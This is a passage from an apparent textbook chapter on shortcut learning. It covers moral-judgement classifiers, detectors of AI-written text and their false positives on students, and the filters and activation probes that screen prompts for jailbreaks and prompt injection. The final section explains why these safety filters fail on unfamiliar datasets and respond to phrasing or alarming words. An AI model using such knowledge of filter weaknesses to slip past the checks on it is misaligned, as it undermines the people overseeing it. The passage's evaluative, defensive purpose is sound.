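Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), in *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, tested how much GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt, using the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS. The largest version of GPT-3 classified 85.8 per cent of the scenarios correctly when the examples had their true labels, and still classified 80.3 per cent correctly when the labels were random.

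Random labels contain no information about right and wrong, or about which words go with which label in ETHICS. The true labels therefore added only 5.5 of the 35.8 points by which GPT-3 beat guessing. Most of its ability must have come from pretraining on text in which people describe and judge one another's behaviour. The smallest version of the model scored only 57.0 per cent, so the prompt alone was not enough.

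The randomly labelled examples could still help, because they show what kind of text to expect and that the answer should be "wrong" or "not wrong", words GPT-3 had already learned. A classifier trained in the ordinary way has to learn from the labels what its outputs mean, so training it on random labels would leave it at about 50 per cent accuracy.

The control shows that GPT-3 can't have reached 80.3 per cent by picking up ETHICS's own word patterns from the examples, but it could have learned a similar shortcut in pretraining. "Kicked" and "stabbed" often appear near expressions of disapproval, and a model that knew only which words people tend to condemn would also do well with random labels.

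The model's mistakes suggest that it relied partly on such associations. Albrecht and colleagues improved the prompt by choosing examples that shared words with the scenario. With this prompt, a newer version of GPT-3 reached 94.5 per cent, slightly above the human workers' 93.7 per cent. Yet it classified breaking a piñata horse's back with a bat as wrong, and packing a dog into a suitcase with clothes and gifts as acceptable. In 59 per cent of its errors, none of the human workers had disagreed with the correct label.

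Albrecht and colleagues also reversed GPT-3's correct verdicts by changing the tone of a scenario. GPT-3 accepted "I poured the hot coffee into the cup" but not "I dumped the burning hot coffee into the cup". It condemned a narrator who ignored friends' warnings about being too drunk to drive, but not one who ignored them and drove home "extremely slowly and carefully". Additional workers confirmed that the rewording left the meaning and the correct verdict largely unchanged. The researchers wrote these cases by hand to cause errors, so the cases show that GPT-3 could fail this way but not how often it would.

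### Contrast sets and edited training data

In 2020, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which small edits to test examples change the correct label. They recommended that people who know the dataset well, ideally its creators, make the edits. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton applied the same idea to training data. They asked crowdworkers to edit texts such as film reviews just enough to change the correct label, and called the result counterfactually augmented data. Unlike counterfactual removal, both methods change the label.

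As with Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments, a classifier that uses only what the original and edited texts have in common gets exactly one text in each pair right, so it scores 50 per cent overall.

*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) presents a contrast set for Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories about people who follow or break a social norm. A classifier based on RoBERTa correctly labelled 99.55 per cent of 2,000 original test items, but 51.6 per cent of 188 items in which Fitzgerald had edited a few words to reverse the correct answer.

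This looks like guessing, but it probably isn't. If the classifier had got the originals of these items right and then ignored the edits, it would have got almost every edited item wrong. A score of 51.6 per cent suggests that it changed its answer in about half the cases. How often it did so depended on what Fitzgerald had edited:

| What the edit changed | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 35 | 71.4% |
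| Behaviour | 107 | 51.4% |
| Occupation | 15 | 53.3% |
| Object | 23 | 26.1% |
| Other wording | 6 | 33.3% |

One of the object edits changed a child's gift to her classmates from cigarettes to candy cigarettes. The sentence is almost the same, but the norm against pressuring people to smoke no longer applies. Fitzgerald suggests that the classifier gave less weight to objects because Moral Stories presents the setting and the characters' roles more prominently.

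Some edits added a misleading judgement without changing the correct answer. Accuracy was 77.1 per cent when the text directly stated the wrong verdict, for instance that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man over a parking space, and 59.4 per cent when the text only implied it. Changing names and genders caused no errors in 324 items, so this classifier does not seem to depend on names as BERT-base did on ETHICS.

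The groups are small, and some of Fitzgerald's new labels are debatable. The classifier also read a description of what happened after the action, so if an edit left that description unchanged, part of the text would still support the old answer. Even so, the in-distribution score of 99.55 per cent did not reveal the problem.

Adding edited examples to the training data doesn't always help. In 2022, Joshi and He found that it can teach a model to use the edited features but keep it from learning other useful, unedited ones. It can also strengthen existing spurious correlations. They attributed this to a lack of variety in the edits.

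The logistic regression from the complaints example shows how this can happen. Suppose editors turn wrong acts into harmless ones by adding that the other person agreed, so that "I hit my brother" becomes "I hit my brother in our boxing match". "Hit" now occurs equally often with both labels, so its weight stays at zero in the first training step, and the classifier learns from "boxing match" instead. The same balancing helps when a word is a misleading cue, such as a name, but here it stops the classifier from learning a relevant word.

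### The same moral value in seven sets of tweets

People may also express the same moral value in different words in different contexts, which makes it harder to decide which words a classifier should use. In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) studied this with 35,108 tweets from seven sources, including Black Lives Matter, the MeToo movement, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators labelled each tweet with one or more of ten moral elements, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal, or as non-moral.

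The researchers trained one BERT classifier for each source and applied SHAP to every tweet. They merged different forms of the same word and added up its scores, which gave a ranked word list for each element in each source. After rescaling the scores, they measured how far two lists were apart:

distance = √(Σ (aⱼ − bⱼ)²) / n

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the scores of word j in the two sources, and the sum runs over the n words that occur in both. Dividing by n is meant to give a smaller distance to sources that share more vocabulary. If the scores typically differ by 1, the distance is 0.1 for 100 shared words but 0.01 for 10,000. A small distance can therefore mean that two classifiers use words similarly or that their sources have many words in common.

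As a check on the distances, 159 crowdworkers compared lists of the ten most influential words. Each task showed the lists for one moral element in three sources, and the worker chose which of two sources was more like the third. Three workers completed each of the 1,050 tasks. The workers' agreement with the computed distances was consistent across sources but varied between moral elements. The distances also correlated strongly with how well a classifier trained on one source performed on another, so they reflect a real difference between the classifiers.

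However, the workers saw only the word lists, so their answers help to show whether the distance matches people's sense of which lists are similar, but not whether SHAP had found the words each classifier relied on. Some lists also rest on very little data. Only 4 of the 5,358 tweets collected for research on hate speech had the label "fairness". Each classifier had also trained on the other six sources before its own, which probably made the lists more alike.

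Wang and colleagues had used a similar comparison to find shortcuts in reviews, assuming that a word that matters in only one corpus is suspect. Liscio and colleagues assume the opposite, that moral language legitimately depends on the subject. Either assumption can be right for a given word. If "shelter" indicated care only in the hurricane tweets, the reason might be that people there were offering shelter to strangers, or that the classifier had learned to mark any tweet about shelters as caring. The difference in scores would be the same in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

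### When is "stole" a reason?

Unlike "Posting", which has nothing to do with atheism, "stole" is closely related to wrongdoing. It means taking something without the right to it, so it both describes an act and implies that it was wrong. A classifier that marks "I stole my neighbour's bike" as wrong because of "stole" is using the same word a person would point to.

In the terms of Joshi, Pan and He, however, "stole" is neither fully sufficient nor fully necessary for a verdict of "wrong". Nobody is at fault in "I stole a glance at my neighbour's bike", and a theft can be described without the word. The word is a reason for the verdict if the model also takes account of who took what and whether they had permission, and a shortcut if the model responds to it regardless of the rest of the sentence.

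Word attribution may give "stole" a high score in both cases, so telling them apart requires edits that separate the word from the act:

| Sentence | Correct verdict | Verdict from the word alone |
|---|---|---|
| I stole my neighbour's bike. | wrong | wrong |
| I stole a glance at my neighbour's bike. | not wrong | wrong |
| I caught the man who stole my neighbour's bike. | not wrong | wrong |
| I rode off on my neighbour's bike and sold it without asking. | wrong | not wrong |

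These edits work because hardly anyone would dispute the verdicts, but other cases are less clear. When Hendrycks and colleagues changed "advised" to "commanded" in a version of the sterilisation sentence, BERT-base's probability that the narrator was clearly wrong rose from 37 to 63 per cent. They describe this as sensitivity to framing, but commanding someone to be sterilised is arguably worse than advising it, so some increase may be justified. Changing Lauren's name to Ruth is a better test because no plausible moral view makes the name relevant.

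Another approach assesses a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. MoReBench, a benchmark described by Scale Labs, scores what language models write about 1,000 moral scenarios against 23,018 human-written criteria. The scores can show whether a model mentions the relevant considerations, but not whether those considerations determined its answer. When Albrecht and colleagues gave GPT-3 the wrong verdict and then asked for the reasoning, it produced justifications for that verdict too.

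## Detectors of AI-written text that recognise their corpus

A detector of AI-written text is a classifier that infers from traces in the writing whether a person or a language model wrote it. It usually learns these traces from two collections with different origins. The human texts may come from novels, web forums or journals, while language models may generate the machine texts from prompts that researchers wrote. Anything that differs between the collections can then predict the label, as the ticket line did in the complaints corpus. If homogeneous training data lead detectors to learn such shortcuts, a detector trained on a few sources should do badly on others, and training on many sources should help.

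### A narrow and a broad benchmark

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) compares two benchmarks from 2025 competitions. PAN CLEF has 23,707 training texts, all essays, news or fiction. Many of its human texts come from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, or from people disguising their style. COLING has 610,767 English training texts of about a dozen kinds, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and scientific papers. Its machine texts come from a wider range of language models than PAN CLEF's.

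Pudasaini and colleagues trained four standard classifiers on properties that software measured in each text, rather than on the words themselves. These properties included the number of paragraphs, the share of pronouns and how much the sentences varied in length. The researchers started with 38 properties and dropped the least useful ones, leaving 30 for each benchmark. One of the classifiers was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

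They report F1, the F-score used in the newsgroup tests. Here precision is the share of texts marked as AI-written that are AI-written, and recall is the share of AI-written texts that the classifier marks as such.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row shows the F1 of a rule that labels every text as AI, calculated from the number of texts in each class.

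| Trained on | Classifier | F1 on PAN CLEF | F1 on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 |
| PAN CLEF | XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 |
| PAN CLEF | Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 |
| PAN CLEF | Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 |
| COLING | Support vector machine | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| COLING | XGBoost | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| COLING | Random forest | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| COLING | Logistic regression | 82.8 | 75.5 |
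| nothing | "AI" every time | 78 | 77 |

XGBoost trained on PAN CLEF lost almost 30 points when tested on COLING, and the other three classifiers lost 19 to 21. Classifiers trained on COLING did about as well on PAN CLEF as on their own benchmark, or better. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's more diverse training data may have produced rules that carry over better. Alternatively, they suggest, COLING may be the harder test, in which case any classifier would tend to score lower on it than on PAN CLEF.

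Comparing scores within one column keeps the difficulty of the test constant. When tested on COLING, the support vector machine did almost equally well whichever benchmark it had trained on, and logistic regression did slightly better after training on PAN CLEF. Only the two classifiers built from decision trees did clearly better after training on COLING. When tested on PAN CLEF, training on COLING rather than PAN CLEF lowered every classifier's score by 13 to 19 points. Much of the asymmetry therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the test.

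The last row further weakens the case for diversity. Of the eight scores on an unfamiliar benchmark, only logistic regression's 82.8 is more than two points above the score for always answering "AI". A classifier that scores below this baseline may still be useful, since F1 gives no credit for correctly labelling human texts, and flipping a coin on COLING would score only about 56. But these results are weak evidence that the classifiers learned much about authorship from COLING's breadth. COLING is also 26 times as large as PAN CLEF, so the comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of size.

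### Scores for properties instead of words

Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to find what the classifiers relied on. The inputs were measured properties of the text, such as length or sentence variation, so a high score applies to one of those properties and can't be traced to a single word.

For PAN CLEF, the most influential property was part-of-speech diversity, which is meant to measure how evenly a text uses nouns, verbs and other word classes. For COLING, the most influential properties were the number of paragraphs and the compression ratio, which is the text's size after gzip compression divided by its original size. Repetitive texts have low ratios. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned patterns specific to each dataset.

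Different rankings are not conclusive, because many of the properties overlap and can share or take each other's credit. The average values of the properties are more informative:

| Property | PAN CLEF, human | PAN CLEF, AI | COLING, human | COLING, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in sentence length (words) | 14.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Paragraphs | 26.4 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
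| Discourse markers (linking words) | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Human texts vary more in sentence length than AI texts in both corpora, but a cut-off of about 11.6, halfway between the human and AI averages in PAN CLEF, would misclassify the average human text in COLING as AI-written. For the last two properties, the difference between human and AI texts reverses from one corpus to the other. For example, AI texts use fewer discourse markers than human texts in PAN CLEF but more in COLING, so a rule learned from one corpus would tend to misclassify texts from the other.

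Pudasaini and colleagues define part-of-speech diversity as an entropy, which could not exceed 5.6 even with 50 word classes, but its average for human texts is 2.3 in PAN CLEF and 12.0 in COLING. The software may have calculated it differently for the two corpora. If so, the classifiers trained on PAN CLEF received meaningless values for their most important input when tested on COLING, and part of their drop in performance is unrelated to how people or machines write.

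### Most human texts marked as AI

The random forest trained on COLING had the best F1 on that benchmark. Pudasaini and colleagues sorted its answers on 10,000 test texts by outcome:

| Outcome | Texts | Median paragraphs | Mean compression ratio | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text marked as AI | 6,141 | 1 | 0.535 | 243 |
| AI text marked as human | 139 | 3 | 0.724 | 177 |
| Human text marked as human | 967 | 17 | 0.628 | 421 |
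| Human text marked as AI | 2,753 | 1 | 0.574 | 221 |

By these counts, the classifier marked 74 per cent of the human texts as AI. An F1 of about 80 does not reflect this because most of the test texts were AI. The competition's official metric, the average of the F1 scores for AI and human texts, would be about 60.5 on these counts.

The classifier seems to treat a single paragraph as a sign of AI writing. Pudasaini and colleagues call this a formatting artefact, because the number of paragraphs can depend on whether the people who collected the text kept its line breaks. The compression ratio depends partly on length, because a short text contains little repetition for gzip to compress. False positives and false negatives were both common in very short texts. Human texts that the classifier marked as AI were most often 34 words long, and AI texts that it missed were most often 14 words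 long.

These figures describe the texts the classifier got wrong, but they don't prove that the paragraphing caused the errors. A direct test would be to join the paragraphs within each of the 967 human texts it got right, which would leave the author unchanged, and count how many it then marked as AI.

### Newer generators and a third corpus

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested the best classifier from each benchmark on texts from three language models released after both training sets were complete. The PAN CLEF classifier missed 23.3 per cent of the texts from GPT-5.2 but less than 1 per cent of those from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The COLING classifier missed 18.4 per cent of the texts from Gemini 3 Pro and about 3.5 per cent from each of the other two models. The test contained no human texts, so the low miss rates are weak evidence that a classifier can recognise AI text if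 it also marks most human writing as AI.

On a third corpus, Ghostbuster, classifiers trained on the narrower data did better. The four classifiers trained on PAN CLEF had an average F1 of 94.6 when combined, compared with 87.1 for the four trained on COLING. Ghostbuster consists of student essays, creative writing and news, which closely match the essays, fiction and news in PAN CLEF, so resemblance to the new texts may have mattered more than breadth. The classifier with the best in-distribution score on PAN CLEF, a support vector machine, averaged only 64.0 on Ghostbuster by itself, so at least one of the other three probably transferred much better. As with the newsgroup classifiers, the in-distribution score would have been a poor basis for choosing a classifier.

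### More generators, same amount of data

In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied the breadth of the training data without changing its size. They used MAGE, a large collection of human and machine texts from many sources, and grouped the language models that wrote the machine texts into seven families. They kept the training set at 12,000 texts and spread it over two, three, four or five families, then tested on a family absent from training.

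Training BERT on text from five model families instead of two raised its accuracy from 72.8 to 78.1 per cent on texts from the OPT family and from 51.2 to 58.1 per cent on texts from FLAN-T5. Four of the five methods that Pu and colleagues compared improved on both. The fifth, which groups similar texts together before it learns the labels, lost a point on OPT and gained half a point on FLAN-T5. Because Pu and colleagues held the volume of training data constant, their experiment shows that diversity helps, but it does not support their conclusion that diversity matters more than volume. It is still much better evidence for the value of broad training data than the comparison of PAN CLEF with COLING. The benefit was limited, though, since even with five families BERT scored only eight points above the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing on FLAN-T5.

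### Peer reviews and the limits of breadth

Detectors that read the text itself have the same difficulty. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a separate RoBERTa classifier on each of four benchmarks and tested it on all four:

- The peer-review benchmark contains reviews of machine-learning papers. The human ones date from before ChatGPT, and five language models wrote the others.
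- MAGE, in this version, covers ten kinds of text and 27 language models.
- FAID's training data consist of student theses and paper abstracts.
- MIRAGE covers five kinds of text, but its training set has only 500 human texts and 500 versions of them that GPT-3.5 had polished.

The table gives the share of machine texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, followed by its AUC.

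| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9%; 1.000 | 3.4%; 0.533 | 34.0%; 0.785 | 26.2%; 0.752 |
| MAGE | 52.9%; 0.931 | 80.1%; 0.982 | 3.8%; 0.718 | 24.2%; 0.787 |
| FAID | 83.2%; 0.949 | 3.5%; 0.551 | 92.4%; 0.997 | 37.5%; 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1%; 0.995 | 11.9%; 0.605 | 4.2%; 0.920 | 78.4%; 0.976 |

In the first row, a detector trained only on peer reviews was almost perfect on new ones but barely better than guessing on MAGE. One would expect this if training on narrow data produces rules that work only on similar text.

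The first column doesn't fit so well. MAGE is the broadest training set, yet the detector trained on it did worst on peer reviews. The detector trained on MIRAGE's 1,000 texts had a nearly perfect AUC on the reviews and caught 89.1 per cent of the machine-written ones. One possible reason is that each machine text in its training set was a polished version of a human text in the same set, so topic couldn't help the detector tell the two classes apart. But this pairing didn't make the detector general, since it caught only 11.9 per cent of the machine texts in MAGE.

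The results also depend on the difficulty of the test. Every detector in the table had an AUC above 0.93 on peer reviews, but no detector trained elsewhere got above 0.61 on MAGE. An older detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 for text from GPT-2, did better than those three on MAGE, with an AUC of 0.725. Shen and colleagues attribute this to many of MAGE's language models being similar in age to GPT-2. The rows are also not fully comparable, because Shen and colleagues used a larger version of RoBERTa for MAGE and MIRAGE than for the other two.

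The detector trained on MAGE did well on one other corpus, HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions. It caught 89.6 per cent of the machine texts there on average, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A detector trained on broad data can therefore transfer well, but the number of sources in its training data doesn't reliably predict which corpora it will do well on.

Shen and colleagues next trained detectors on three of the benchmarks combined and tested them on the fourth. The table compares the AUC of the best of these detectors with the average AUC of the three detectors trained on one benchmark each.

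| Tested on | Average of three single-source detectors | Trained on all three sources | Trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.958 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| MAGE | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.982 |
| FAID | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| MIRAGE | 0.789 | 0.868 | 0.976 |

Pooling beat the average in every case, but it closed the gap only for peer reviews. On FAID, it did worse than the detector trained on MIRAGE alone, which had an AUC of 0.920. Some of the gain may come from model size, since the pooled detector used the larger RoBERTa and a smaller one did worse on all four tests.

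### Why near-certainty gives no warning

Shen and colleagues tested whether a detector gives uncertain answers on unfamiliar texts. They trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. The same language models generated the AI-written texts in training and testing, so only the kind of text was new.

The detector gave 99.4 per cent of 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts a probability of AI authorship of either at least 95 per cent or at most 5 per cent. Only 69 per cent of these near-certain answers were right. It gave 3,019 of the human texts, or 60.4 per cent, a probability of at least 95 per cent of being AI-written. These were nearly all of its roughly 3,080 near-certain mistakes, so it hardly ever mistook machine text for human.

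This asymmetry may come from the design of the test. The machine texts came from familiar generators, so they would still have some familiar features. The human texts came from an unfamiliar source and could lack the features of the nine human sources in the detector's training data. If the detector had learned to recognise those sources, it would classify human text from any other source as AI-written.

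Detectors are confident because of how they are trained. The logistic function converts a classifier's total of 2.9 into a probability of 95 per cent, and a total of 9.2 into 99.99 per cent. Even after a classifier can separate its training texts, more extreme totals still lower the loss, so training keeps pushing them further from zero. The loss does not reward moderate probabilities for texts unlike those in the training set. The probability therefore measures how strongly a text displays the learned cues, but not whether those cues distinguish AI-written from human-written text of that kind.

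The average AUC in this experiment was still 0.934, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If most human texts score 98 per cent and most machine texts score 99.99 per cent, the AUC is high even though a cut-off of 95 per cent flags both groups. A stricter cut-off would separate them, but finding it requires human texts from the new source. Even when the cut-off was reset for each kind of text to give a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector caught 58.8 per cent of machine texts on average, compared with 80.1 per cent when all ten kinds were in the training data.

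A high AUC can also hide a small group of badly misjudged human texts. If 5 per cent of human texts score higher than every machine text and the rest score lower, the AUC is 0.95, but the detector catches no machine texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Something similar probably happened to the detector trained on MIRAGE, which had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2 per cent of machine texts.

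Shen and colleagues partly repaired the fault by adapting the detector with ten human and ten machine texts from the new source. This raised the average share caught from 58.8 to 62.5 per cent, and combining the adapted detector with the original raised it to 69.0 per cent. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), Borile and Abrate found neurons in a trained detector that responded to the kind of text or its style instead of its authorship, and suppressed them to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data.

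### What a high score means for a student

Suppose that 200 students hand in essays and 20 used AI. If a detector scores these essays as Shen and colleagues' detector scored unfamiliar texts, it will flag, with a score of at least 95 per cent, nearly all of the 20 and about 109 of the 180 honest students. About 84 per cent of the flagged students will be innocent. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag only about two honest students.

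Turnitin reports a false positive rate below 1 per cent for whole documents, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. But the false positive rate depends on the kind of text tested. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) set a single threshold to flag 5 per cent of human-written 50-token passages from three sources combined. It flagged 13.2 per cent of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8 per cent of the news passages. They recommend against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

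In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers of English had written before ChatGPT existed, so almost every flag was a false positive. The share of manuscripts flagged ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the detector. A detector based on RoBERTa flagged 93.1 per cent and one trained on MAGE flagged 16.7 per cent. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models, flagged almost none, but a low rate on human texts doesn't show that a detector can find AI-written ones.

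Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional editor, which changed the style but kept the author and content. After editing, the rate for the detector trained on MAGE fell to 7.6 per cent, while the rate for another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, rose from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing. The opposite changes suggest that the detectors respond to different features of style. A second detector may therefore offer some support if it agrees with the first, but if they disagree, the results don't show which is right.

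Newsday reports that Turnitin rated a history essay by a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State 100 per cent AI-generated. The student, Orion Newby, denied using AI, but the university found him guilty of plagiarism and rejected his appeal. In January 2026, a judge called the university's findings "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to clear his record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). The ruling doesn't establish why the essay scored 100 per cent. But the score alone could not have proved that Newby used AI, because a detector that has learned the wrong cues can give scores just as high as a reliable one.

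Pudasaini and colleagues advise institutions to treat a detector's score as one piece of evidence alongside drafts and human review, and to ask how the detector performed in tests on writing like their students'. A university could run such a test itself by giving the detector essays its students wrote before ChatGPT was released and counting how many it flags.

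## Filters for malicious prompts that recognise the dataset

Companies that offer a language model to the public often use a filter, a classifier that labels each prompt malicious or benign before the model answers it. Malicious prompts include requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (attempts to get around the model's safety rules) and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in an email, web page or other document so that a model handling the document for someone else will obey it. The filter has to catch these without blocking ordinary requests.

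A second language model can check every prompt, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of the service. They studied cheaper filters for Google's Gemini that classify the numbers the model already computes as it reads a prompt. Their findings informed filters that Google now uses. But they also found that this kind of filter is fragile when prompts differ from the training data, and that broad generalisation required diverse training data as well as a better design.

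### Knowing the source is almost enough

Developers usually train and test a filter on a pool of public datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper by Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity, examines a pool of 18 datasets containing 105,034 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. Fomin merges two similar datasets for most purposes, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, and five, including a collection of company e-mails, contain only benign ones. The other six contain both, although two of them are more than 90 per cent malicious.

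Anything that identifies a prompt's source dataset therefore helps to predict its label. By Fomin's counts, a rule that recognised the dataset and always gave its more common label would be right about 90 per cent of the time. A rule that scored each prompt by the proportion of malicious prompts in its dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97. Neither rule would take into account what the prompt asked for.

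Some sources are very easy to recognise. The two merged datasets contain about 10,000 attempts to extract a password, all with the same instructions telling the model to keep the password secret. These instructions predict the malicious label as reliably as the ticket line predicted a complaint, even though the defender wrote them.

Other safety datasets have similar weaknesses. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested 14 public ones with a classifier whose only input was which words and word pairs occurred in each text. Its AUC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Some of those words are legitimate evidence, since dangerous requests often mention dangerous things. But a filter can score well on such a dataset without understanding the request.

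### Probes and sparse features

A language model represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Fomin's experiments, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. Fomin used logistic regression, with one weight per activation, and left the language model unchanged. The probe uses the activations for the last token of the user's message, where the model has combined information from the whole prompt.

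In principle, a probe can do better than a word count, because activations can reflect what a request means. But activations also reflect the request's language, format, length and topic, and the probe can use any of these if they predict the label.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because researchers generally think each one responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the activations. The one Fomin used for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for an average token. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as e-mail formatting, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

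A probe can use these features as its input instead of the raw activations. If feature j has strength zⱼ in a prompt and weight wⱼ in the probe, then

contribution of feature j = zⱼ × wⱼ

This is gradient times input, applied to features instead of words. Because the probe is linear, the contributions add up exactly to its score, apart from a constant. They describe the probe faithfully, but a person still has to label each feature, and the label may be wrong.

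### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The standard test for these filters is five-fold cross-validation. Researchers divide the pool at random into five parts, train the filter on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on each part. Every source appears in both the training and test data, so the test is in-distribution.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation repeats a held-out-source test for every source. For each of the 17 datasets, Fomin trained a new probe on the other 16 and used it to score every prompt in the held-out dataset. Fomin then computed a single AUC from the combined scores, because AUC cannot be calculated for a dataset with only one label.

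| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gap between cross-validation and the stricter test at 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded scores give 16.9 for the smallest model. On Llama, the chance that a random benign prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rose 22-fold, from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. The four models scored almost the same in cross-validation but differed by up to nine points on the stricter test. On one dataset, accuracy ranged from zero to about 99 per cent depending on the language model, so an average over many datasets is a poor guide to performance on any particular one.

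Recognising the source can't explain the whole gap. A mark shared by every prompt in a mixed dataset does not help separate its malicious prompts from its benign ones. Yet on five of the six mixed datasets, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out. (Fomin excluded the sixth because 95 per cent of its prompts are malicious.) The probe probably also learned patterns that distinguish the classes within one dataset but not elsewhere.

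Shortcuts cause only part of the gap. A left-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that no other source covers, or its creators may have used different criteria to label prompts as malicious. When Fomin left out whole categories of prompt instead of single datasets, AUC fell by a further 2.8 points, so the probe does learn something useful from related datasets. Combining scores from 17 separately trained probes may also lower the AUC, because a score of 0.3 from one may mean the same as 0.6 from another. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

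About 10.5 per cent of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Leaving a dataset out of training does not remove the copies in other datasets, so the test was slightly too easy.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) also compared 15 prompt injection detectors and found that their detection rankings transferred poorly between benchmarks. The best detector on the two benchmarks for AI agents had not trained on data from either, but it had trained on inputs of a similar form. False positive rates did transfer between those two benchmarks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation that leaves out one dataset at a time, to test whether a cut-off chosen on some datasets still works on others.

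### Phrasing and alarming words

Leaving a dataset out of training shows that a filter fails on new sources, but not which cues it relied on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for the cues by editing prompts. They trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset, so every difference between the two sources predicted the label. The probes classified over 98 per cent of held-out prompts from the same datasets correctly, but their accuracy on unseen datasets was between 4 and 99 points lower. A naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the same-dataset test, so that test hardly required the language model's activations.

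Wang and colleagues then made a contrast set by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless, while keeping the grammar and length. The probes had classified at least 98 per cent of the original prompts correctly, but they called most of the edited ones malicious, with accuracies between 8 and 37 per cent.

The next test removed the original phrasing by having GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless prompts from two of the edited datasets. Accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. Together, the two edits are strong evidence that the probes relied on how people had worded the malicious prompts, although a paraphrase can also change a prompt's length and vocabulary.

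The probes also relied on alarming words. They wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts that contained them, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes can use information beyond a prompt's words. The training set, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming vocabulary by design. On types of prompt held out of training, probes on four language models reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73.

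The probes' advantage was smaller on prompts from other authors, where they scored 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. They also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm. Cut-offs that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of those in the other set.

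### A probe for the dataset's identity

Fomin trained a classifier to predict from a prompt's activations which dataset the prompt came from. It was right for 96.6 per cent of prompts when it used the sparse features and 89.1 per cent when it used the raw activations, compared with about 14 per cent for always naming the largest dataset.

This score shows that information about the source is available to the filter, but not that the filter relies on it. Fomin measured the overlap between the dataset classifier and the filter by comparing their weights. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its score depends only on how far a prompt lies along that direction. Fomin took the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets. Only about 9.2 per cent of the filter's weight vector lay within them, though this was well above the 0.4 per cent expected by chance (16 out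 of 4,096).

### A retention score for each feature

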